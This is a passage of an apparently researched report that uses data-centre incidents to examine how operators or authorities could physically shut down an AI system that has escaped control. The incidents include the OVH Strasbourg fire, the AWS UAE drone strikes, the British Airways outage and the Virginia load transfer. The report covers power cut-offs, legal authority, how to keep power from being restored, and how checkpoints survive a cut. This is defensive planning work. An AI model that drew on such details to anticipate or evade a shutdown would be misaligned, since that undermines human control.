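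BEA-RI's times are probably the most reliable. Its report came out after the fire service's, and its investigators had also spoken to the utility, which cut the supply and should know when it did so. The disagreement still shows how hard it can be to tell, from inside a burning site, which power source is keeping the equipment live.

### Why the power stayed on so long

The site had no general cut-off that staff could easily reach in a fire, so the grid, the generators and the batteries had to be dealt with separately. Each posed a different obstacle.

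The utility, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux, could have cut the grid supply at several points. It had already ruled out working on the secondary substation that fed SBG2, because OVH owned it. By the time its crew arrived, the fire had grown, and the secondary substations were close to where the firefighters were working. The crew could not get permission to cut the power at the customer's substation either, because of the danger from the fire. The utility then disconnected the site remotely at its own substation upstream, 23 minutes after the crew had arrived.

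The utility could in principle have cut the grid supply much earlier, since nobody had to be on site to do it. But that alone would have started the generators, which came on automatically even if the building was on fire. OVH's staff had to disable them first, and finished doing so for SBG2 at 01:13. If the utility had cut the supply then, SBG2 would have lost grid power 37 minutes sooner.

The batteries were the last power source left. Nobody had precise information on how long they would run, but BEA-RI estimates that they lasted about 20 minutes after the grid and generators went off, until about 02:10. The fire service recorded that current was still present at 02:14. BEA-RI treats this as confirming its estimate, but it means that at least some batteries lasted longer, possibly because the load fell as the fire destroyed servers.

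Nobody on site seems to have opposed cutting the power. OVH had called the firefighters itself, and its on-call staff found electrical specialists to help them. BEA-RI says this help was especially necessary because the fire service had no prepared plan for the site. Even so, the grid supply stayed on for 51 minutes after the request. Servers away from the flames may have kept running throughout that time, and perhaps until their batteries ran out.

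An EPO in each server room would have stopped the computers much faster, but it would probably have left the burning power rooms live and so done little to help the firefighters.

How much the electrical delay added to the damage is uncertain. BEA-RI lists it as one of four factors that helped the fire spread, along with the design of the buildings, the lack of automatic extinguishers and the shortage of water. According to the investigators, the firefighters had a single hydrant that delivered less than 60 cubic metres an hour. OVH (2022), in its formal reply to them, says there were two hydrants. The firefighters asked for a pump boat at 01:49, but it didn't arrive until 02:57. If the power had gone off an hour earlier, they could have worked closer to the fire and used the water they had, but they would still have been short of water.

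### What the other customers lost

The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, but nobody was hurt. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites across 464,000 domain names were unavailable, according to public estimates that BEA-RI quotes. They represented nearly 18% of the internet addresses that OVH had active in the previous two weeks. DCD later reported, as OVH prepared to go public, that the fire had affected some 65,000 customers and could cost the company €105 million.

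Claims Journal (2021) reports that one of those customers, the public relations agency Caroline Charles Communication, had its data at another site but lost its email during Paris Fashion Week. The websites of the news outlet eeNews Europe also went offline.

These totals combine damage from the fire with the effects of the power cut. Customers in SBG2 lost their machines, and often their data, to the fire, while those in SBG3 and SBG4 lost service mainly because the site had no electricity. The day after the fire, OVH described the unburned buildings as "currently switched off but undamaged", according to Computer Weekly's *OVHcloud datacentre fire* (2021). This slightly overstated the condition of SBG3, because BEA-RI found that the fire had reached the passage connecting it to SBG2. A two-hour fire wall protected the rest of SBG3, though staff had left some fire doors open as they evacuated.

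Restoring the surviving buildings took far longer than cutting their power. OVH first shut down all the site's services for safety checks. It planned to restore power to SBG3 on 17 March, a week after the fire, and to SBG1 and SBG4 two days later, according to DCD. It expected restarting the servers in SBG3 to take another six to eight days. On that schedule, some customers whose servers the fire had not reached would be offline for about two weeks.

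The work needed far more people than the three who had been on duty. OVHcloud's *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasburgo* describes more than 30 employees working in shifts around the clock. Contractors helped restore power, network and cooling, and strengthened what was left of SBG2.

On the night of Friday 19 March, a second, smaller fire filled a battery room in SBG1 with smoke. OVH gave up on restarting the building and moved its servers elsewhere, DCD reported. By 1 April, 22 days after the first fire, OVH had restored 95% of the rented virtual servers in SBG3 and 99% of several other services there, according to OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021). SBG3's power equipment malfunctioned the same day.

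More than 140 customers joined a legal action against OVH, seeking over €10 million. According to DCD, they accused the company of doing too little to prevent the fire, protect their data and compensate them. None of those complaints is about the decision to cut the power. An operator that switched off a healthy site to stop one customer's AI system would find the outage harder to defend, because its other customers would have lost service without a fire.

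### What the investigators recommended

BEA-RI concluded that a data centre must be able to disconnect itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It also called for simple ways to disable the generators and other backup, and for emergency procedures written in advance by the operator and practised with the fire service. Without these measures, the investigators wrote, the redundancy that normally keeps customers online can hinder the rescue. They added that a power cut stops computing for thousands of users, some of whom provide vital services, so operators should plan for one when they design their systems.

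Other recommendations would make firefighting less dependent on cutting the power. An automatic extinguishing system can spray water while the electricity is still on, because nobody has to hold a hose nearby. Putting the power rooms in a separate building, or on the ground floor of a fire-resistant one, makes them easier for a crew to reach.

The recommendations aren't binding, though OVH had two months to say what it would do about them. BEA-RI decided that the risk from data centres did not justify regulating them as hazardous industrial sites, and preferred that France's cybersecurity agency consider the industry's own fire guidance when certifying companies such as OVH. Whether another French data centre has a general cut-off may therefore still depend largely on its owner, its insurer and the local fire service.

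OVH replied in July 2022 that fire services had inspected all its sites worldwide within four months of the fire. It said it had written emergency procedures for cutting the power and revised each site's electrical documents to make them easier for fire crews to understand. It was also moving power and battery rooms into separate buildings where it could.

A remote cut-off for each zone, which OVH was still working on at the time, is the change most useful for stopping an AI system. OVH wanted to avoid cutting off customers in parts of a site that an incident had not reached. An operator that knew which zone held a suspect system could use the same switch to stop it and leave everyone else online. But the zones would have to match how the operator assigns machines to customers, and a large training run might fill several zones.

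### The strike on AWS in the UAE

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each divided into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres that should keep working if another zone fails. The UAE region had three zones, which AWS calls mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3 (az1, az2 and az3 for short).

According to AWS status updates collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), objects struck az2 at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS at first didn't confirm that an Iranian attack was responsible and referred 404 Media to its status page. More than a day later, it said drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and another had landed near one in Bahrain.

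| UAE time | AWS's report | Time since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30, 1 March | Objects strike az2 and start a fire | – |
| 17:19 | Power problem in az2 | 49 minutes |
| 21:41 | Still awaiting permission to restore power to az2 | 5 hours 11 minutes |
| 06:01, 2 March | No estimate of when power will return | 13 hours 31 minutes |
| 09:59 | New connectivity problems in the region | 17 hours 29 minutes |
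| 10:46 | Power problem in az3 | 18 hours 16 minutes |
| 04:19, 3 March | Drones directly struck two UAE facilities | 35 hours 49 minutes |

How quickly the power was cut is uncertain because AWS's times conflict. In one update, AWS put the cut to az2 at about 4:00 p.m. local time, but it put the strike that supposedly led to the cut at about 4:30 p.m. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from a networking company that uses AWS, gives 4:51 p.m. as the start of the problem, but this may only be the time of AWS's first alert, which was posted that same minute. If the strike did happen at 4:30, az2 had a power problem no more than 49 minutes later.

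AWS's account mentions the grid supply and the generators but not the batteries. The batteries might have lasted several minutes, or the strike or fire might have disabled them.

At 9:41 p.m., more than five hours after the strike, AWS said in an update that it was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The same update appears in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). AWS didn't say who had to give permission, though it later mentioned working closely with local authorities. It didn't announce over the next two days that it had received permission, and on 3 March it switched to sending updates directly to the customers it considered affected.

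### What happened when the second zone failed

Losing az2 did fairly little harm to customers who had spread their applications across several zones. AWS's main storage service, which is designed to survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. Within about two and a half hours of the strike, AWS moved most of its services' traffic away from az2. Customers with machines only in that zone lost them, and some networking commands failed across the region.

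An AI service built the same way would also survive the loss of one site. To stop it, someone would have to cut power to every zone where it could run, before it moved or restarted elsewhere.

The second power problem, in az3, disrupted the service far more. Storage began failing at high rates, and customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region, even in az1, where existing ones still worked. The web console and command-line tools for controlling machines also failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' usual backup plans covered the failure of only one zone at a time.

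Sources differ on why az3 lost power. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) says that authorities cut the power to two clusters of data centres. In its updates, AWS said the fire department cut power only at az2 and described the failure at az3 as a localised power issue. AWS later said that drones had struck two UAE facilities. The second was probably az3, and damage from the strike could have interrupted its power supply. AWS's account is safer to follow because AWS ran the buildings and Reuters was relying on AWS's status page.

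Many companies that build their own services on AWS lost them as a result:

- In Snowflake's *AWS*, an incident notice, the data analysis company told customers in the region that they might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data.
- Kong, which makes software that connects applications, moved its Middle East service to another region, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By the evening of 2 March, UTC, customers' systems could connect again, but customers could not yet change their settings.
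- Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) reports degraded service for customers running its software platform in the UAE region and advises them to recover from backups in another region.
- The database company MongoDB told customers to move out of the UAE region. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* adds that its customers in Bahrain couldn't move at all, and that data held only there had no way back.

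The strikes damaged the buildings' structures, and firefighting caused water damage in some cases, AWS said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). On 2 March, the company expected recovery to take at least a day because it had to repair the cooling and power systems and ensure its staff would be safe. By 30 April, it expected recovery to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

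On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore the data and resources held only in az2. In the same statement, preserved in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, AWS said it was still working on az1 and az3 but didn't explain what had happened to az1, which had been running normally in early March. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that AWS also couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

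AWS hasn't said how much of the loss came from the strike, the fire, the water or the power cut. The power cut probably caused the least. In Strasbourg, most of the machines that had only lost power came back within a few weeks, while those in the burned building never did.

### Who may order the power off in a fire

In both cases, firefighters on private property asked for the power to be cut or cut it themselves. Their right to do this comes from general fire and emergency laws, not from rules about data centres.

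In France, the local government code puts a rescue commander in charge of all public and private resources used in an emergency operation. The commander, normally a fire officer, works under the mayor or, in a larger emergency, under the prefect, who represents the national government. When danger is imminent, the commander can take the measures needed to protect the public and the crews, and then report them to the mayor or prefect. These measures plainly include ordering a power cut at a burning data centre.

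The Strasbourg fire shows the limits of such legal authority. The order to cut the supply came at 00:58, before the first crew's recorded arrival, but the site had no switch to cut all power. The order could take effect only after OVH's staff had disabled the generators and the utility had found a safe place to disconnect the grid.

In England and Wales, section 44 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters do anything they reasonably believe necessary to put out a fire or protect life or property, including forcing entry to a building without the owner's consent. Obstructing them without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Opening breakers in a burning data centre would fit this wording. But the section deals mainly with what firefighters do themselves, so it may help them less when only the owner's engineers know how to disable the generators.

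Neither law would obviously allow a fire officer to switch off a data centre because an AI system in it had escaped control. The English power also covers emergencies other than fires, but only for the tasks that the law assigns to the fire service in those emergencies, which don't clearly include stopping dangerous software. A commander would have a much stronger case if the system had caused a fire or put people in immediate physical danger, though the purpose of the shutdown would still be to deal with that danger.

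A French prefect has a wider power that isn't limited to fires. When the available means can't handle an urgent threat to public safety, the prefect can requisition property, services and the people needed to operate them until the threat has passed. This could include the engineers as well as the equipment. The prefect would still have to show that an AI system posed such a threat, which could be difficult to do quickly.

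### How the two shutdowns compare

| | Strasbourg, 2021 | UAE (az2), 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | No general cut-off, emergency procedure or fire service plan for the site | AWS has not described any |
| Who cut the power | The utility cut the grid, and OVH disabled the generators | The fire department cut both |
| Speed | 51 minutes from the request to the grid cut, and 2 hours 29 minutes until no current remained | Power problem within about 49 minutes of the strike |
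| Who controlled restoration | OVH, after safety checks | At first, authorities whose permission AWS needed |
| Power returned | Planned for a week later in SBG3 | No date announced |
| Permanent loss | SBG2 and four rooms in SBG1 | Data and resources held only in az2 |

The UAE fire department may have been faster, but the times don't prove it. The 51 minutes in Strasbourg start at the firefighters' request, while the 49 minutes in the UAE start at the strike and include the time the firefighters took to arrive. It is fairer to compare the UAE's 49 minutes with the hour and 15 minutes between the alarm and the grid cut in Strasbourg, but drones may have damaged the electrical supply in the UAE before anyone shut it off.

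The more useful difference is who cut the power. In Strasbourg, three organisations had to act in the right order, and the utility spent 23 minutes on site finding a place to disconnect the supply. In AWS's account, a single organisation shut off both sources. A crew that can do this, or can direct someone who knows how, doesn't have to wait for the owner and the utility to agree. AWS hasn't said whether its own staff showed the firefighters what to switch off, so the case doesn't show how far an outside crew could get without the owner's help.

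Planning matters most for the generators and batteries, because they are inside the site and differ from one building to the next. A fire service can visit beforehand to learn where the controls are and how long the batteries last. Visits and drills would be just as useful for stopping an AI system, but the plan would also need to cover an owner who won't help, which is unnecessary in most fire plans.

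OVH decided when to restart each building, subject to the safety checks and its own repairs, but AWS had to wait for someone else's permission for at least the first several hours.

An official who ordered an AI site shut down would need to keep the owner from restoring power, as a fire crew can while it controls the scene. The official could post guards at the substation and generators, padlock the breakers open or have the fuel removed. The official would also have to specify who could lift the order and on what evidence. A fire crew can inspect a building and see that the danger has passed, but people would have to judge whether an AI system was safe to restart, and the owner and the official might disagree.

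## British Airways in 2017 and the damage done by losing and restoring power

On Saturday 27 May 2017, a British Airways (BA) data centre near Heathrow Airport lost power for about 15 minutes. BA cancelled hundreds of flights over the holiday weekend, disrupting travel for about 75,000 passengers. The company blamed the damage mainly on the way the power came back. If BA was right, anyone who plans to cut power to an AI hall should plan the restart as carefully as the shutdown.

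### What BA said happened

BA's chief executive, Alex Cruz, initially blamed a power surge that occurred at 9:30 that morning, according to The Register's *BA IT systems failure* (2017). On 31 May the airline said the site had first lost all power, and the surge when it returned had overwhelmed the servers, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017).

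In a leaked email to staff, Bill Francis, head of IT at BA's parent company, IAG, said that someone had overridden a UPS. This cut the power at once and bypassed both the batteries and the generators. A few minutes later, he wrote, the power came back "in an unplanned and uncontrolled fashion", which physically damaged the system.

On 5 June, IAG's chief executive, Willie Walsh, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply. Weiss and Katz (2017), in *British Airways*, report that the engineer had permission to be on site but not "to do what he did". Walsh also said that BA could have solved the problem within a couple of hours with a controlled restart, according to One Mile at a Time's *IAG CEO Denies That British Airways Had An "IT Failure"*.

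The National Grid told The Register that its network near Heathrow had no problems that weekend, and the local distribution company said the surge could have happened on the customer's side of the meter. That fits BA's later account, since switching inside a building can cause a surge that the grid company does not detect. James Wilman, a data centre consultant quoted by International Airport Review, objected that surge protection, a UPS and good earthing should have protected the equipment. But if someone had overridden the UPS, as Francis wrote, the equipment may have lost some of that protection.

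| Question | What BA or IAG said | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| How did the power go off? | An engineer disconnected a supply, or someone overrode a UPS | Who did it, why, and with which switch |
| How did it come back? | In an uncontrolled way that caused a surge | Who restored it, and what voltage reached the equipment |
| What broke? | Servers and communications hardware | How many machines, and which parts |
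| Why didn't the second data centre take over? | The sudden loss prevented a controlled move to other sites | Why the backup arrangements failed |

CBRE, the property company that managed the data centre for BA, said at the time that nobody had determined the cause of the outage. BA commissioned an independent investigation but had not published it when its lawsuit against CBRE became public, according to ch-aviation's *British Airways sues CBRE over IT meltdown in 2017*. The companies later settled without any admission of liability or published terms, according to Computer Weekly's *British Airways settles legal claim with CBRE*. DCD's *BA and CBRE settle dispute over 2017 data center outage* notes that the public still didn't know what had happened or who was to blame. BTW Media later reviewed the public record and found no investigation report.

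The cost is better documented. British Airways (2017) recorded £56 million of extra compensation and baggage claims in its half-year accounts. IAG put the cost at €65 million, or £58 million, according to the BBC's *British Airways owner IAG says IT chaos cost £58m*. Early estimates were as high as £150 million. Weiss and Katz count 479 cancelled flights on the Saturday and 193 on the Sunday, plus some on the Monday. Business Traveller's *IAG profits soar despite British Airways failure* (2017) gives 726 cancellations in total.

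### How a cut and a restart can harm equipment

The capacitors in a computer's power supplies drain after the power goes off. When it returns, they recharge all at once, and each supply may draw several times its normal current for a few milliseconds, a surge called inrush current. If a whole hall restarts together, the combined inrush can trip breakers or pull the voltage down, and the hall may lose power again. Most power supplies limit their own inrush, but restoring power to one group of racks at a time is still safer.

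Voltage transients are brief spikes or dips that can occur when a breaker interrupts a large current or a load moves between badly matched sources. The power swings of AI training also cause transients, some of which develop in less than a millisecond, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The paper also cites recent specifications that allow a rack's supply voltage to deviate by only about 3% in tests of such swings. These tests vary the chips' power draw, so they don't show that the equipment would survive a surge from the building's supply.

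The evidence of damage is strongest for storage. *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (2018) describes experiments that repeatedly cut power to drives, reproducing the voltage drop in a real data centre. Drives failed even with their internal cache turned off, so losing cached data could not explain every failure. The failure rate depended heavily on what the drives were doing when the power was cut.

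Power supplies can also fail to recover when power returns. According to an HPE advisory reproduced by BugZero, in extremely rare cases, supplies in Superdome Flex servers stay in a fault state after one of their two feeds is restored. The server keeps running on the other feed, so staff may not notice the fault until they turn that feed off and the machine stops.

The other mechanisms are plausible but have much less evidence. Chips cool quickly after a power cut, and the solder and other materials around them shrink by different amounts. Years of such cycles can crack a solder joint, but one shutdown adds only one cycle. Condensation forms on surfaces colder than the dew point, which is about 13 °C in a hall at 24 °C and 50% humidity. It could form if chilled water kept flowing through idle equipment, but is unlikely in racks that use warmer coolant.

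Leaks might start when seals shrink or when pumps restart and the pressure jumps. In the best-documented case from a computing cluster, though, the leak came before the shutdown. In August 2025, staff at a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, found coolant leaking in racks used by Harvard researchers, then shut off power and water to the racks. Some of the racks came back nearly three days later, according to IsDown's *Outage in FAS Research Computing* (2025).

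| Mechanism | Evidence that one power cut or restart causes it |
|---|---|
| Corrupted or failed storage | Strong: laboratory tests and operators' reports |
| Inrush current | Strong as physics, but few published cases of damaged computers |
| Power supplies that don't recover | Moderate: a manufacturer's warning without a failure rate |
| Voltage transients | Moderate: BA blamed one but published no measurements |
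| Thermal shock | Weak for a single shutdown |
| Condensation | Weak: depends on coolant temperature and humidity |
| Leaks | Weak: leaks are common enough to plan for, but their link to power cuts is mostly asserted |

### How many machines fail to come back

No operator of a large AI cluster seems to have published a failure rate for GPUs or their power supplies after a power cycle. Most studies count failures during normal running. For example, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a large US system, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs. Neither reports how often working GPUs fail when their power returns.

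The most useful recent case is an outage at the AI cloud company Lambda on 14 February 2026, when a power failure at one of its data centres restarted 246 GPU servers at once. They came back quickly, and Lambda later reported that every server at the site had power and a network connection. Even if none of the 246 failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, because the sample is small. Lambda's notice also doesn't rule out a faulty GPU inside a server that started normally.

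Storage was slower to recover. Lambda was still working on it more than three hours after the outage, according to the timestamps in Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026). Some customers then had to restart their virtual machines to reach their files.

Older figures from AWS also suggest that permanent losses are rare. AWS reported that fewer than 0.01% of the storage volumes in the affected availability zone could not be recovered after a power failure in Sydney in 2016. Hard drives had failed in a few storage servers, and AWS could not automatically restore a volume if both its copies were on failed machines. The Register (2019) reported that 99.5% of the systems affected by another AWS power failure were back within hours. Some of the rest were on hardware that the power loss had damaged.

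Small sites report worse results. According to IsDown, staff at Georgia Tech could not remotely turn on 54 servers, including 19 GPU servers, after a power and cooling outage. Some may only have needed someone to press a button. In *DGX A100 does not power up after power outage*, a post on an Nvidia forum, Wayne wrote that one of four GPU servers would not start and another had a different fault. People seldom post to say that everything restarted normally, so such reports probably exaggerate the risk. For a large AI hall, a reasonable guess is that well under 1% of servers would need repair and that storage would be the most likely to lose something important.

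### The training work a sudden stop destroys

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run. It holds the model's weights, the state of the training algorithm and the run's position in the data. If the run stops, it can restart from the last checkpoint but has to repeat everything it did after that. In one run on 480 GPUs, the failure of a single GPU was enough to force a full restart, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025).

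The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, has enough detail to work out the loss for a large run. Reflection trained the model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, and 77% of that time went into work that it kept. It saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The run's first 3,547 steps were 0.75% of the total, which gives the length of a step:

- 3,547 ÷ 0.0075 ≈ 473,000 steps in the whole run
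- 21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.77 ÷ 473,000 ≈ 3.1 seconds per step
- 250 steps × 3.1 seconds ≈ 13 minutes between checkpoints

If the power goes off midway between two checkpoints, the run loses about 6.4 minutes of work on every GPU:

6.4 minutes × 6,144 GPUs ÷ 60 ≈ 660 GPU-hours

That is about 0.02% of the GPU time in the whole run. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $3,300. If the newest checkpoint were unusable, the run would have to go back another 13 minutes, and the loss would triple to about 2,000 GPU-hours.

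A power cut is more likely than a software crash to leave a checkpoint unusable. Reflection's system first copies each checkpoint into the servers' memory, and a separate program then writes it to storage. That program can still finish writing if the training software crashes, but not if the servers lose power.

Getting the run back to full speed takes longer than repeating the lost work. Reflection's run needed 103 recoveries, or about five a day. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the GPUs took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their usual efficiency. Several power failures made all of the company's GPUs unusable for a time, but the company doesn't report how many were damaged.

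In Reflection's later reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and learned from the results, any attempt interrupted by a failure had to restart from the beginning. If a system fails while answering users, it loses the unfinished replies, but the model remains in storage.

### Restarting in stages

A staged restart brings back the building's power first, then the cooling, the network and storage, and finally the computers. After a UPS failure in 2025, Brookhaven National Laboratory restored power by switching the affected distribution units to a bypass, then restarted the chillers and pumps before the computers. The network also has to come back early. During an outage in Ireland, AWS restored power to many servers, but customers still couldn't reach them because most of the network equipment was off.

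HPE's *Recover from a Liquid Cooled Cabinet EPO Event* gives a procedure for the company's supercomputers. Staff check for damage, then find and fix the cause of the EPO. They then pause the software that automatically turns equipment on. Next they clear the emergency state from every cabinet that shares the same cooling, all at once, because the state may persist if they miss one. About five minutes after they restart the software, it begins turning on the cabinets, switches and computers. Staff then bring up the high-speed network and start the operating systems.

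The electrical steps may take only minutes, but checking storage and finding faulty machines can take much longer. In April 2026 the whole Holyoke data centre shut down after losing its cooling, which stopped every running job. Full power returned five hours and 21 minutes later, according to IsDown's *MGHPCC power loss* (2026). One tenant, the New England Research Cloud, kept its incident open for ten days, according to IsDown's *MGHPCC Power Loss is causing our system-wide unavailability of NERC services* (2026).

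The other restart times below come from AWS, DCD's *How California's wildfires took down a supercomputer*, NERSC, Purdue RCAC's *All Clusters & Services Restored* (2026) and IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026). NERSC is a US government computing centre in California that ran the Cori supercomputer and now runs Perlmutter.

| Event | Time to restart |
|---|---|
| AWS in Sydney, 2016: power off for 81 minutes | Over 80% of affected machines and volumes within 1 hour 14 minutes of power returning, and nearly all machines within about 8 hours |
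| Cori, 2019: two orderly shutdowns | 6 to 8 hours each |
| Perlmutter, 2025: three days without power for maintenance | Planned for the same day or the next, depending on storage checks |
| Purdue University, April 2026: campus power failure | The next day |
| AWS in Virginia, May 2026: overheating and power loss | 26.5 hours, including restoring the cooling |

A large AI hall would probably need most of a day to restart if its cooling and storage were undamaged. An operator could restart it sooner by skipping the checks, but BA's account suggests that this would be risky.

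### How much an orderly shutdown would save

NERSC had about five hours' warning before the utility cut its power in 2019. It spent two to three hours shutting down its Cori supercomputer because its director feared that a sudden outage might break some parts. It lost no data, but the restart still took six to eight hours. An orderly shutdown therefore doesn't avoid the largest loss, which is the time the machines spend idle.

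The comparison below uses Reflection's 6,144 GPUs and assumes the hall takes seven hours to restart in either case. It also assumes storage that writes 100 gigabytes a second, which would save Reflection's 7.7-terabyte checkpoint in 77 seconds.

| | Sudden cut | Orderly shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the chips | Under a second after the last breaker opens | A few minutes for one training run, or hours for a shared system like Cori |
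| Training work to repeat | About 660 GPU-hours on average | Almost none |
| GPU time idle during the restart | About 43,000 GPU-hours | About 43,000 GPU-hours |
| Risk to storage and hardware | Small, but with no good published rate | Smaller, though some machines may still fail to start |

Damaged hardware could easily cost more than repeating the lost training. If a rack costs $8 million, as Kaiser estimated, one of the 18 compute trays in an NVL72 would be worth perhaps $400,000, more than a hundred times the $3,300 cost of the repeated work. The main reason for an orderly shutdown is therefore to protect equipment and stored data.

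If the operator is trying to stop an AI system it no longer controls, those savings may not justify giving the system more time to run. However, a sudden cut erases the contents of memory, which investigators might need to work out what the system had been doing. Neither method deletes saved checkpoints, so someone could restart the same system from storage once the power is back.

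## What happened when Virginia data centres left the grid in July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line in Northern Virginia. Over the next minute and a half, data centres that had been drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid switched to their own backup power. Engineers call this a load transfer, and it was the largest that PJM, the grid operator serving 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, had experienced. Nobody had ordered the switch, and the rest of the grid was still working.

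If a utility disconnected the same sites on purpose, the result would be much the same. The computers would keep running on backup power, and the sudden fall in demand would disturb the grid for everyone else.

### Two waves in 91 seconds

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account alongside preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. Dominion found that the conductor had come out of a metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. This caused a short circuit, and the breakers at both ends of the line opened within two to three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds).

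The breakers then closed again automatically. Reclosing usually restores the line because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage nearby.

| Time | Event | Since the first fault |
|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Line opens, recloses at once and opens again | – |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line recloses and opens again | 16 and 21 seconds |
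| 07:56:33 | First wave: 2,970 MW leaves the grid | 24 seconds |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time, then stays open | 76 and 81 seconds |
| 07:57:40 | Second wave: 1,099 MW leaves the grid | 91 seconds |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Dominion connects equipment that lowers the voltage | about 3 and 4 minutes |
| 08:06 | PJM's supply and demand are back within limits | within 9 minutes, by PJM's count |

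PJM thinks the data centres probably left the grid because of how their equipment responds to abnormal voltage. A similar event in July 2024 suggests a more specific cause. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that many data centres had controls at the time that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these controls switched the site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. In both 2024 and 2026, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, so the same kind of control may have caused much of the first wave. Neither PJM nor Dominion has confirmed this.

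The second wave had a different trigger. According to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on PJM's news site, the loss of the first data centres pushed the grid voltage too high, which caused more to leave. The timing is less certain because PJM's readings show the whole fall in demand by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Neither company explains the difference.

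### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the loss range from about 3,000 MW to more than 4,000 MW, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,970 MW | Dominion's estimate of the first wave |
| More than 3,000 MW | Early reports based on PJM's operating data |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
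| 4,069 MW | Dominion's two waves added together |

McLaughlin reported more than 3,000 MW for Reuters that day, and POWER Magazine later published the same figure. PJM's total may be slightly lower than Dominion's because demand elsewhere usually rises on a summer morning, which would hide part of the fall. The two waves may add up to more than either total because some data centres had returned to the grid before the second wave. The best estimate of the fall is probably between 3,800 and 3,900 MW, which was almost 4% of PJM's demand and 22% of demand in Dominion's area.

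### Why the computers kept running

In 2024 the voltage near the data centres fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. The computers cannot tolerate dips that long, so their UPSs had to take over. An engineer who designs electrical systems for data centres wrote in POWER Magazine that a transfer like those in July 2026 counts as a success inside the building, because the equipment works as its owner configured it and the computers keep running.

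Grid operators object more to data centres staying on backup after the voltage recovers than to the few seconds on battery. An ordinary battery UPS can return its load to the grid soon after the recovery, but a site with a dip counter stays on backup until someone intervenes. Staff also typically have to transfer the load back by hand at a site with a diesel rotary UPS, which uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load until its engine starts. In July 2024, about 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours. In July 2026, customers moved their load back within 30 minutes, according to Dominion.

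Ed Baine, who runs Dominion's utility business, said the company normally expects data centres to stay connected through such a fault, according to Baxtel. Some probably did, since the two main data-centre clusters in Northern Virginia have a peak combined demand of about 6,400 MW by Dominion's figures, well above the load that disconnected. The clusters may not have been at full load that morning, however.

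For anyone trying to stop an AI system, the half hour before the data centres returned to the grid matters more than the return itself, because thousands of megawatts of computing and cooling equipment ran without grid power and the owners decided when to reconnect it.

### How a sudden loss of load affects everyone else

A grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. When demand suddenly falls, steam and gas keep driving the generators as hard as before, so the generators speed up and the frequency of the alternating current rises. In the United States the frequency should be close to 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and in July 2026 it reached 60.092 Hz. If the frequency rises too far, power stations may disconnect to protect themselves, which could turn a surplus into a shortage.

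PJM's generators were still producing electricity for the customers that had disconnected, and much of this surplus flowed into neighbouring grids. PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. Its control room operators then told power stations to produce less.

Voltage rises for a different reason. Heavy current normally lowers the voltage along a line, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it again. When the current falls suddenly, the capacitors keep raising the voltage and it becomes too high. In Virginia, some capacitor banks disconnected automatically. To lower the voltage further, operators connected large coils called reactors, and nearby power stations adjusted their output.

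Bob Marshall, chief executive of Ting Labs, told McLaughlin that customers in Northern Virginia had reported lights flickering at home and noises from refrigerators and air conditioners. The company's network of 1.4 million electrical sensors picked up disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM said the event did not affect the grid's reliability, and there were no reports of a wider blackout.

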